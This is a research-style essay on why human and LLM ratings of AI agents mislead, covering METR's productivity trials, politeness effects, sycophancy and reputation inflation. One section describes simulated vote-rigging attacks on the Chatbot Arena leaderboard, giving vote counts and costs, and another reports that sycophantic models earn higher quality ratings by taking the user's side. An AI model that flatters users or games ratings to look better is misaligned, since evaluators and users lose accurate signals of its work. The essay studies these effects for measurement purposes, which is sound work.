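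A majority vote keeps the experts' judgments independent but discards the minority's view. In 15 of the 26 runs that the ScopeBench majority labelled as in scope, one or two of the five experts had marked a violation. The benchmark's LLM judge flagged nine of the 26 runs, and all nine count as false positives. Eight of them were among the 15 disputed runs, and Caldwell and colleagues point out that the LLM judge mostly disagreed with the majority where the experts were divided. A client whose systems the agent was testing would surely want to know if the vote was three to two.

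Settled labels can also make an LLM judge look more accurate than people. In the phone study, the best LLM judge matched 90.9% of the final labels, while annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time. But when two annotators disagree about whether a run succeeded, only one is wrong. If their mistakes were independent, each annotator was right about 94% of the time, so the LLM judge was probably slightly less accurate than a typical annotator.

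For questions about timing, Modgil suggests keeping the spread of verdicts, for example by recording what share of annotators flagged each action. This would also work for questions about scope. A developer could then distinguish a run that all five experts flagged from one they disagreed about, although the shares would be very coarse with only three annotators.

None of these methods catches a mistake that every annotator makes, because nobody takes a second look at a run unless the verdicts differ.

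## Developers' estimates of time saved, and how expectations shift

In early 2025, experienced programmers studied by METR estimated that AI had saved them a fifth of their time on average, but their tasks had actually taken longer with it. The researchers noticed the error only because they had a second measure to compare with the programmers' estimates.

### METR's first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, typically a couple of hours long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor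 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI available (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had saved them 20%.

The 19% slowdown also comes from self-reports of how long developers spent on each task, although it is often described as a clock measurement. The self-reports were accurate enough, giving a slowdown of 24% on the tasks with usable screen recordings, compared with 25% from the recordings themselves. Developers also predicted task times reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

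The developers knew how long their tasks took but misjudged how AI affected that time. To judge the effect, a developer has to know how long the same task would have taken without AI, and nobody did a task both ways. The coin flip makes up for this by providing similar tasks to compare.

The raw average was 34% longer with AI, but the coin flips had happened to assign slightly harder tasks to AI. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

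log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI is allowed, otherwise 0) + δ × log(predicted time without AI)

Here β compares tasks that the developer expected to be equally long. A β of 0.174 means that tasks took 19% longer with AI, since e^0.174 is 1.19. The developers made their predictions before the coin flip, so the flip couldn't have affected those predictions.

It is less clear why AI felt faster. Some developers said it made the work easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. People may mistake an easier task for a quicker one. In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and some of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

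The slowdown applies only to a few experts working on code they knew very well, with models that are now old. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slowed down most developers, even at the time. The finding that developers misjudged the effect is more robust. Even if AI lengthened tasks by only 2%, the bottom of the interval, an estimate that it saved 20% would be off by 22 percentage points.

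### Tasks that developers kept out of the next trial

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It followed this with a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The table puts all the results on the same two scales:

| | Change in task time | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Early 2025, measured** | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x |
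| **Early 2025, developers' estimate** | −20% | 1.25x |
| **Late 2025, returning developers, measured** | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x |
| **Late 2025, new developers, measured** | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x |
| **Early 2026 survey, median estimate** | −67% | 3x |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up. But if we treat the two trials as independent, the change from +19% to −18% is larger than chance would usually produce (p of about 0.02). AI had probably become more useful to these developers, although only 10 of the 16 returned and they worked on different tasks.

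Task selection is the bigger problem. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and halves the time for the other 40, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps 30 of those 40 out of the trial, the remaining 70 tasks take 65 hours with AI instead of 70, and the trial finds a saving of only 7%.

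Some developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Others left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. If those were the slow tasks, losing them made working without AI look faster than it was. Timing tasks also became harder, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited and had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

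METR thinks AI probably speeds up developers now, and by more than these estimates suggest. The missing tasks are a good reason to expect a larger effect. METR also relies on conversations with participants, which are weaker evidence given what the first trial found. A refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that AI is faster either, since most participants in the first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down on average.

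METR's recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem of missing tasks by giving every participant the same one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Because everyone could use AI, people who dislike working without it had no reason to stay away, but the pilot can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

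### What a threefold speed-up means

The 3x speedup reported in METR's survey can overstate the value of AI even if respondents answered honestly. METR asked separately about the speed of people's work and its value to them, their team or their leadership, and the median answers to the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x.

Suppose a developer using AI works 25 hours in a week. The developer spends 20 hours on important work that would have taken 25 hours by hand, and 5 hours on dashboards that would have taken 50. All of this would have taken 75 hours without AI, so the developer can truthfully report working three times as fast. But if nobody needed the dashboards, the week produced as much value as 25 hours of work by hand.

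METR has other reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Researchers also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. In the two cases where they could inspect public work, they were confident that the person had overstated the gain.

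Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. That is close to the 1.25x speed that the trial's developers thought they had reached, and well above the 0.84x that METR measured. The 1.3x could be right, because the respondents were different people and were estimating value, not speed. But they may also have been making the same overestimate a year later.

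Records of work don't depend on memory, but they still need interpretation. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the estimated gain in research output under a standard economic model is 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. If AI-assisted code uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the estimate drops to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree.

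Saving time for one person can create more work for another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms. AI agents made coding more productive, but code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the gains didn't fully carry through to the firms' output. A developer's estimate of time saved could therefore be accurate for their own work but omit the extra time spent by reviewers.

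### Where the 6% figure comes from

According to Label Studio's *What is the difference between task completion and task correctness?*, self-reported completion explains only 6% of verified outcomes, and AI agents show "the same pattern at scale". The page gives no source for applying the figure to agents.

The 6% comes from *How Reliable Are Self-Reported Task Completion Rates?* (2015) by MeasuringU, a firm that studies how easy products are to use. The firm combined four studies, none involving AI, in which 838 people tried to do tasks on websites and then said whether they had succeeded. On average, 93% said they had completed a task, but only 33% verifiably had.

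Across the 34 tasks, the correlation between the two completion rates was 0.24, so one rate accounts for about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in the other. This figure describes how well self-reports distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, not the percentage of people claiming success who were right.

The estimate is also imprecise. With 34 tasks, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.11 to 0.53, so the true share of variance explained could be anywhere from 0 to 28%. More than 90% of users claimed success on 28 of the tasks, which left little variation to correlate. Other usability studies found stronger relationships. Sauro's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* cites correlations of 0.44 between users' performance and their preferences, and 0.51 between ratings after a task and completion rates.

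The two averages are more useful here than the 6% because they allow a comparison with the base failure rate. In 100 attempts with those averages, 93 people claim success and 33 succeed. If all 33 who succeeded claim success, 60 of the 93 claims (65%) are false. If the seven people who didn't claim success all succeeded, 67 of the 93 claims (72%) are false. The base failure rate is 67%, so a claim of success was very weak evidence of success, much like the high ratings from the customer-service panel. However, some participants may have felt that they had done enough even where the researchers counted the task as incomplete.

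### Better work and lower ratings

Satisfaction ratings have a further problem when someone compares them over time: the people giving them get used to better work. Consumer researchers have a model for this called **expectation disconfirmation**, which Richard Oliver set out in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). In its simplest form:

satisfaction = performance − expectation

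Suppose an agent improves from 6 to 8 on some scale of quality, while users come to expect 8 instead of 5:

| | Performance | Expectation | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version** | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| **Later version** | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In an **expectation shift**, the agent's work gets better but users are less satisfied with it, so anyone who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the new version was worse.

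Oliver's own model is less simple. He tested it on people's reactions to a flu vaccination programme, and treated satisfaction as depending on the expectation itself as well as on the gap. People who expect something good tend to judge it more favourably. One way to write this is:

satisfaction = *a* × expectation + *b* × (performance − expectation)

If *b* is 1 and *a* is 0.2, satisfaction in the example still falls, from 2.0 to 1.6. If *a* is 0.5 instead, satisfaction rises from 3.5 to 4.0. It rises whenever *a* is more than a third of *b*. The model therefore predicts only that the change in ratings can differ from the change in the work, not that ratings must fall when expectations catch up with performance.

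Satisfaction depends on the performance people perceive. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They lost time instead, but they thought they had saved 20%, so as far as they could tell, AI had nearly met their expectations.

METR's later trial is good evidence that expectations of AI have risen. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial doesn't show how much rising expectations change people's ratings of agents, because METR didn't ask anyone to rate the same work on two dates.

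A company could measure the shift in expectations by having a panel re-rate old conversations mixed in with new ones, without dates. Suppose the panel gave the January conversations an average of 4.2 stars at the time, but in June gives them 3.7 and the new conversations 4.1. The published averages would show a small decline, from 4.2 to 4.1, even though the agent had improved by 0.4 stars by June's standards.

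This doesn't work for live users, who can't have January's problem again. For them, the company can run an A/B test of the old and new versions, as Chen and colleagues did with OpenHands. Both groups then start with similar expectations, as long as users don't know which version they have. Telling one group that it has the new model could make the groups' expectations differ again.

### Graders who change their criteria

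Standards can also shift within an afternoon of grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade the outputs of language models using a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often worked them out only by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". Standards also drifted over a longer period in Awan's study of code review.

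Suppose a grader reads 50 conversations from agent A and then 50 from agent B, and partway through starts marking agents down for leaving out delivery dates. Agent B will get lower scores even if both agents leave out the dates equally often. Shuffling the conversations spreads the stricter grading across both agents, so it adds noise to the comparison without favouring either one.

Forbidding graders to change their criteria would make the scores more consistent but could make them less valid. The new criterion may be a good one, since customers do want to know when a parcel will arrive. It is better to let the grader settle on the criteria during a practice batch and then regrade everything from the start.

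### Judges who believe the system is usually right

High expectations can also make people accept wrong answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 UK freelancers 48 difficult questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, and updated their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

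The researchers had told participants that the model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. After doing their own research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The research helped a little, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Participants chose the correct answer 73% of the time when they received research suggestions written by GPT-4, and 74% when they didn't. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer without doing any research.

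Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding nothing is evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake, and 20 minutes of reading about surgery may not be enough for someone with no medical training. Checking an agent's work has the same difficulty. A user who glances at a long contract and sees no errors has learned little about whether it contains any.

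Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from participants' beliefs about the model, because everyone received the same description. Some wrong answers may have been persuasive, or the correct information may have been hard to find. Researchers could isolate the effect of belief by showing everyone the same answers and telling half of them that the system is right 75% of the time and the other half that it is right 50% of the time.

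## Whether people are polite when they rate a machine

The **politeness effect** is a rise in a rating that occurs because the thing being rated asks for the rating, or is present when someone else asks. For example, a diner who found the soup too salty may still praise it when the cook asks. Similarly, an agent that finishes a job and asks "How did I do?" could receive inflated ratings, even from users who know that the task failed. These users are being polite, whereas a customer may spare a worker a low score because it could cost the worker money. Researchers have looked for this effect with machines since the early 1990s, and the earliest studies found the strongest results.

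### A computer tutor that asked about itself

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) ran two experiments of 30 people each, one with a text-based computer and one with a computer that spoke. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, gave the participant a 12-question test and marked it. Everyone got the same facts, the same questions and the same mark, 8 out of 12. The program also praised its own teaching, so that a favorable opinion would clearly be the polite one.

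Participants then rated the tutor on 21 items, such as how helpful or fair it had been. Ten did so on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical computer elsewhere and ten on paper.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives results for the text-based version. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 compared with 2.5. This is consistent with politeness, because white lies tend to vary less than honest opinions.

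These experiments became standard evidence for the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know computers have no feelings. The hypothesis is still influential, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, bases its discussion of politeness on it.

The effect may have been real, but the reported sizes are unreliable because each group had only ten people. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, ranged from 1.07 to 2.06, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. With groups of ten, *d* has to reach about 0.94 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it less than a fifth of the time, and only when it estimated the effect at nearly twice its true size.

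### Attempts to find it again

In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people did seven tasks on a handheld computer or smartphone. They listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present than when it was absent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were being polite to it.

In *Media Equation Revisited* (Hoffmann et al., 2009), 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, an animated character. Max then asked some of them for ratings, while others filled in a paper questionnaire, either facing Max or in another room. People rated Max's competence higher when Max asked than when they filled in the questionnaire in front of it. The other three scales showed no significant difference, and neither did any comparison with the group in the other room, who should have felt freest to criticise. One significant result in eight comparisons is weak evidence, because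 eight independent tests would produce at least one by chance about a third of the time.

In Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), a hidden operator controlled a humanoid robot called Pepper, which chatted with each of 107 students for about a minute and a half, asking about pets and favourite colours. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet asked the student to rate Pepper and the conversation. Neither rating differed significantly between the groups. With about 36 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.67 standard deviations or larger.

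FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1999 paper and marks it as failed. Heyselaar's experiment, a much closer replication, used the original script, facts and self-praise on modern desktop computers. It had 132 people in the two conditions it compared, while the original had 20. The average rating was 5.7 in both conditions. The study had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.5.

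| Experiment | People | Machine rated | Effect when it asked for its own rating (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nass, Moon and Carney | 30 in each of two experiments | Desktop computer | 1.07 to 2.06 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 63 | Animated character | 0.66 for competence, not significant on three other scales |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch, against another robot | 107 in all | Robot | 0.41 for likability, 0.07 for the conversation (neither significant) |
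| Leichtmann and Nitsch, against a tablet | 107 in all | Robot | −0.06 for likability, −0.38 for the conversation (neither significant) |
| Heyselaar | 132 | Desktop computer | −0.03 |

The 95% interval around the last figure runs from about −0.37 to 0.31, which rules out an effect close to the original in size but not a small one. Another experiment, with 108 people, found practically no difference (0.015) between ratings collected on the smartphone being rated and ratings collected on another phone supplied by the researchers. Pooling these two results with the comparison between robots gives an effect of roughly 0.1 (interval −0.14 to 0.33) if we use the robot's likability, or about zero if we use the ratings of the conversation. If star ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3, an effect of 0.1 is about an eighth of a star.

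### Was it ever there, or did it wear off?

Heyselaar thinks the original effect was real but depended on novelty. In the early 1990s, people used computers mainly for email and word processing, and a computer that commented on their answers was unusual. Alternatively, the effect may never have been sizeable, and two small experiments may have exaggerated it.

The novelty explanation doesn't fit some of the studies that failed to find politeness very well. Only 5 of the 107 people who met Pepper had taken part in a robot experiment before, and none of the people in the handheld study had used such a device, yet neither group was noticeably polite to the technology. In *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which nearly repeats a 2019 study, a human-sounding tone still made a chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier study. Novelty wearing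 off could explain this, but effects also tend to shrink in replications when the first estimates were too high.

A variant of the hypothesis attributes the effect to social cues such as a voice or a face. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) warns that human-like chatbots may lead people to give more socially acceptable answers. Pepper had many of these cues, but the students didn't rate it as significantly more human-like than the tablet.

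For an agent that converses and then asks for a rating, the explanations make different predictions:

- If the effect was never robust, ratings should be about the same whether the agent or a plain form asks.
- If it depends on novelty, newcomers should give inflated ratings and regular users shouldn't. The average would then fall as people got used to the agent, even if its work stayed the same.
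- If it depends on social cues, it should last, and be largest for agents that speak or express feelings. Even a text-based agent has more of these cues than the 1990s tutor, which called itself "this computer".

The evidence best fits a small or absent politeness effect, but no published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested this directly by having a language-model agent ask some users to rate it and a third party ask others. Related studies leave the question open. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people rated an AI interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, but the researchers' criterion for success was a mean above the midpoint of the scale, and raters' politeness could help an interviewer meet it. *Talking Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference in satisfaction between a lifelike animated interviewer and a text chatbot. This is slight evidence against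 an effect of social cues, but the study didn't vary whether the interviewer being rated or someone else asked for the rating.

Indirect evidence also suggests that people feel less obliged to be polite to a machine. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a person or an agent that performed equally well. People behaved less generously toward agents and felt less moral concern, including guilt, but they were similarly satisfied with the interaction.

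A company with many users could easily test this directly. At the end of each task, it could collect the rating through either the agent or a plain form, chosen at random, and then check the outcome against its records. Detecting an effect of 0.2 with 80% power would take about 400 ratings in each group. The test should include failed tasks, because people have little reason to lie about good work. Leichtmann and Nitsch point out that the conversation in their study was pleasant and error-free, so participants may have had little reason to inflate their ratings out of politeness. If politeness mainly raises the ratings of failures, it will increase the false-accept rate by more than its average effect on ratings suggests.

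How politely people talk to an agent while it works is separate evidence from how they rate it. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which users' politeness faded faster with an AI than with a human. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label politeness and other features in about 250,000 conversations with Claude. But how politely people give instructions may not match how generously they rate the agent.

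### Courteous agents and better scores

An agent's own politeness can also raise its score, because people sincerely prefer dealing with a polite agent. Changing who asks for the rating won't remove that preference.

Both things happened in an experiment by Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*. Twenty-one people made a pretend omelette with three versions of a robot assistant, rated each one from 1 to 5 and chose one for the job:

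| Version | Dropped an egg | Spoke and apologised | Average satisfaction | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 2.23 | 6 |
| B | Yes | No | 2.00 | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 2.76 | 15 |

Version C took about 50% longer than the others, but most people still preferred it to the version that made no mistakes. At the end, C asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. At least nine people seemed not to know how to answer. One told the robot yes, then chose A in the questionnaire. Another wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. Some people may have been polite to the robot, but only C asked the question, so their answers can't be compared with answers to the other versions.

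C also told people what it was about to do, and several valued that, so the preference for C isn't purely a reward for good manners. The sample is also small. If people had no real preference between A and C, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur about 8% of the time.

Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) varied politeness and correctness separately in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* and got the opposite result. Across two experiments with 59 engineering students, a robot fetched coloured cubes or drove through a maze to find letters. The polite version greeted people, offered them choices and didn't impose its own plan. People liked the polite robot best when it made no mistakes, but they rated a strict robot that was correct above a polite one that made mistakes.

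Those mistakes were obvious, since a student who pressed the black button and got a red cube could see the error without relying on what the robot said. BERT's mistake with the egg was just as visible, so visibility alone can't explain why the two studies disagree. BERT apologised and tried again, whereas Kumar and colleagues tested general good manners, not apologies. A customer who can't see whether a refund went through has less evidence to weigh against an agent's pleasant manner. In GAUGE, a respectful tone did not indicate that the agent had succeeded.

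Politeness raises some scores but not others. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, people rated polite feedback-givers as more benevolent and direct ones higher on agency. *Impact of politeness and performance quality of android robots* found that people who dealt with a polite agent were less likely to think a different one would do better, whether the task had succeeded or gone slightly wrong. This matters for ratings because a user who doubts that another agent would do better has less reason to complain about this one.

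Agreeing with users can also raise a model's ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about personal conflicts. Participants rated the responses about 9% higher in quality when the model took the user's side. For one of the experiments, the researchers chose conflicts in which most people judged the user to be in the wrong. Taking someone's side changes the advice as well as its manner, so this is weaker evidence about courtesy than about how much people like approval.

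### Ways of asking that reduce politeness

The simplest remedy is for someone other than the agent to ask. This removes the awkwardness of criticising the agent directly, as it did for the woman who changed her answer about BERT. The star rating that OpenHands shows after each piece of work nearly does this, but it appears in the same window as the agent's messages, so a separate survey would be more clearly independent. Heyselaar suggests, however, that people may now assume all computers are connected, so participants could have been equally polite on both machines.

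Users who don't want to hurt the developers' feelings can be franker if their ratings are anonymous. The students who rated Pepper said they had thought about "the human behind the machine" to a moderate degree, averaging 3.3 on a five-point scale. Developers can still match anonymous ratings to outcomes by giving each task a random code. Anonymity doesn't help if the user feels sorry for the agent itself.

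Asking a judge to compare two results cancels any generosity that applies equally to both. This includes differences between raters, such as the tendency of more agreeable people to give conversational agents higher ratings, which *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022) reports. But the comparison can still favour the more courteous agent, as in this invented example:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
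|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Added by the agent's courtesy | 0 | 0.6 |
| Added by the judge's politeness | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Rating when the agent asks** | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| **Rating when a third party asks** | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| **Rating from a judge who sees only the work** | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Agent B is rated 0.3 higher than Agent A whether or not the judge is being polite. Agent A is rated higher only when the judge sees the finished work without the conversation. In customer service, where courtesy is part of the job, a company can have someone read the messages and score manner separately. Comparing the agents also can't show whether either one completed its task, since a judge may prefer the better of two failures.

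## Ratings by people who gain from the score

Some raters give generous scores only out of politeness, but others gain from them, such as a developer who reviews their own agent or a customer who gets a discount for giving five stars. **Collusion** is an open or tacit arrangement in which a rater gives a favourable score because the rater or the rated party gains from it.

A false high rating pays when

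*B* > *C* + *p* × *F*

where *B* is what the rater and the rated party gain between them, *C* is the cost of giving the rating, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty. Suppose a five-star review would bring an agent's developer $40 in extra sales, and a stranger will write one for $5. If the marketplace catches 2% of false reviews and fines the developer $500 for each, the expected cost is $5 + $10 = $15, so the review pays. If it catches 10%, the expected cost is $55 and the review no longer pays.

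Collusion is most obvious when an agent's owner or paid supporters cast the votes. Two developers can also agree to praise each other's agents, which leaves no payment to trace. In tacit leniency, a rater withholds a low score without any arrangement, because it would hurt the person being rated. Leniency is almost impossible to punish, since nobody can prove that a customer's opinion was insincere.

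### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user submits a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The main ranking covers text answers rather than completed tasks, but a public ranking of agents could work the same way. A high rank is good publicity, so a model's owner has a reason to want extra votes for it.

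In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers at Google and four universities simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the leaderboard. They assumed that the attacker could usually recognise the target model's answers and voted only when that model appeared.

| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
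| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The model in fifth place already had 47,703 votes, so about 7% more votes would have moved it to first place. The attacker would have had to submit far more prompts than votes, because most pairings didn't include the target model.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient strategy than the one in the table. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's rank. The strategy in the table needs around 10,000 or more to gain a single place. Both figures count every pairing the attacker sees as a vote.

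Both teams warned Arena in 2024, before publishing. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting suspicious users, and it discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. It then began adding logins and more tests to tell people from bots. These defences work mainly by raising *C*. Limits on each account force an attacker to obtain many accounts, and logins make each account more expensive. The Google-led team estimated that an attack would cost about $440 with no defences, nearly all of it for preparation.

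The researchers also proposed ignoring repeated prompts, which would force an attacker to come up with new ones at an estimated cost of about $2.20 each, or about $450,000 for the 206,000 prompts in the table. They also suggested publishing slightly altered ratings, which would make some dishonest voters easier to spot but the leaderboard less accurate. No defence is complete, since a rich enough attacker could hire people to vote.

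These results show only that manipulation was possible in simulation. When the Google-led study came out in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attempt might go unnoticed.

People with no connection to an AI company can now gain from the votes too, by betting on the result. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a 2026 post on the security company's blog, describes a betting market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the year, judged by who has the top model on Arena's text leaderboard at noon on 31 December. Castle reports no case of anyone rigging Arena for a bet, but it describes a suspicious case in music. In June 2026, a song briefly reached first place on Spotify's US chart, and a betting market paid out on that result. Spotify later removed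 more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth. Nobody has publicly shown that the streams and the bets were connected.

### Rising ratings in online labour markets

Tacit leniency is harder to detect than purchased votes, and the best evidence for it comes from people rating other people. Filippas, Horton and Golden (*Reputation Inflation*, 2019) studied a large platform where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. The average public rating of a freelancer rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts rated five stars rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces they could get data for.

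The freelancers may simply have got better. To find out, Filippas and colleagues needed a second measure of how satisfied employers were. In April 2013, the platform had begun asking employers privately whether they would hire the same person again, and promised not to show the answer to the freelancer or to other employers. The same employers also gave a public rating:

| Private answer: would you hire again? | Share of employers | Gave 4 stars or more in public | Gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
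|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |

More than a quarter of the employers who privately said they would definitely not rehire someone still gave that person at least four stars in public. Almost none gave a low public rating to someone they would rehire. The public ratings were still informative, since about 15% of all employers gave a negative private answer, compared with about 5% of those who publicly gave more than 4.75 stars. These figures compare public ratings with employers' private opinions, so they don't show how often the work itself had failed.

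Later, the platform replaced the private question with a score out of ten. Between June 2014 and early 2015, the average private score fell while the average public rating for the same contracts rose slightly.

Written comments provide a longer record. Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from early comments, then applied it to later ones. By early 2016, employers were giving an average of 4.86 stars, but the model predicted 4.25 from their comments by the old standard. They estimate that lower standards caused between 57% and 68% of the rise, depending on which comments they used for training. The 2020 version of *Reputation Inflation* reports that employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

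### Why employers were lenient

Filippas and colleagues explain this with a model in which an employer who received bad work gives a good rating anyway if

*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*

Here *b* is the value the employer places on telling the truth, Δ*w* is the income the freelancer would lose from a bad rating, and *c* is the share of that loss that the employer feels, perhaps through guilt or because they expect complaints. If a bad rating would cost the freelancer $200 and the employer feels 5% of that, honesty has to be worth more than $10 to the employer.

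They tested the idea using a change the platform made in March 2015, when it started to show each freelancer's average private score on their profile. The platform updated the average only after every five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. The scores soon began to rise, although the comments hardly changed. On average, the gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments grew by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. The increase is small, but it is in the direction the model predicts.

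The scores were nearly anonymous, so Filippas and colleagues think employers mainly wanted to avoid harming freelancers, rather than to avoid retaliation. Pressure probably still played some part in the public ratings, since 20% of employers in a survey said they had felt pushed to be more positive. Trading favours is a less likely explanation, because the platform hid each side's rating until both had rated or the deadline had passed. Neither side could reward the other for a rating it had seen. Filippas and colleagues cite research which found that the share of five-star reviews fell by only about 1.5 percentage points when Airbnb introduced a similar rule.

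The model doesn't fully explain why ratings kept rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that as high ratings became normal, a given low score did more damage, so employers became more reluctant to give it. But their model has only two ratings, good and bad, and the damage from a bad rating shrinks as more employers lie, because a good rating is then weaker evidence about the freelancer. The model therefore predicts a rise that slows and levels off, which matches the data. It would need more than two levels to explain how four stars came to seem bad.

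### What carries over to AI agents

An agent doesn't lose income when it gets one star, and Zhou, Corbett and colleagues found that people feel less guilt toward agents than toward other people. Filippas and colleagues expect no inflation in ratings of products such as films, where the rater doesn't feel the harm a bad rating does. Customers should therefore be less lenient toward a large company's agent than toward a freelancer, though they could be more lenient if they know the developer. Filippas and colleagues mention a study in which travellers left fewer bad reviews once hotels began replying to reviews, though the hotels hadn't improved.

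Votes from owners and exchanges of favours apply more easily to AI agents. They may even become easier to arrange, because software can now act as the customer, the worker and the reviewer.

The clearest evidence comes from *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard for agents that trade with strangers. It uses blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can add a record to for a small fee. The August 2025 draft sets up three registries. One identifies agents, one records clients' feedback, and a "validation registry" records independent checks of the work. Someone choosing an agent could see separately whether clients liked it and whether its work passed a check.

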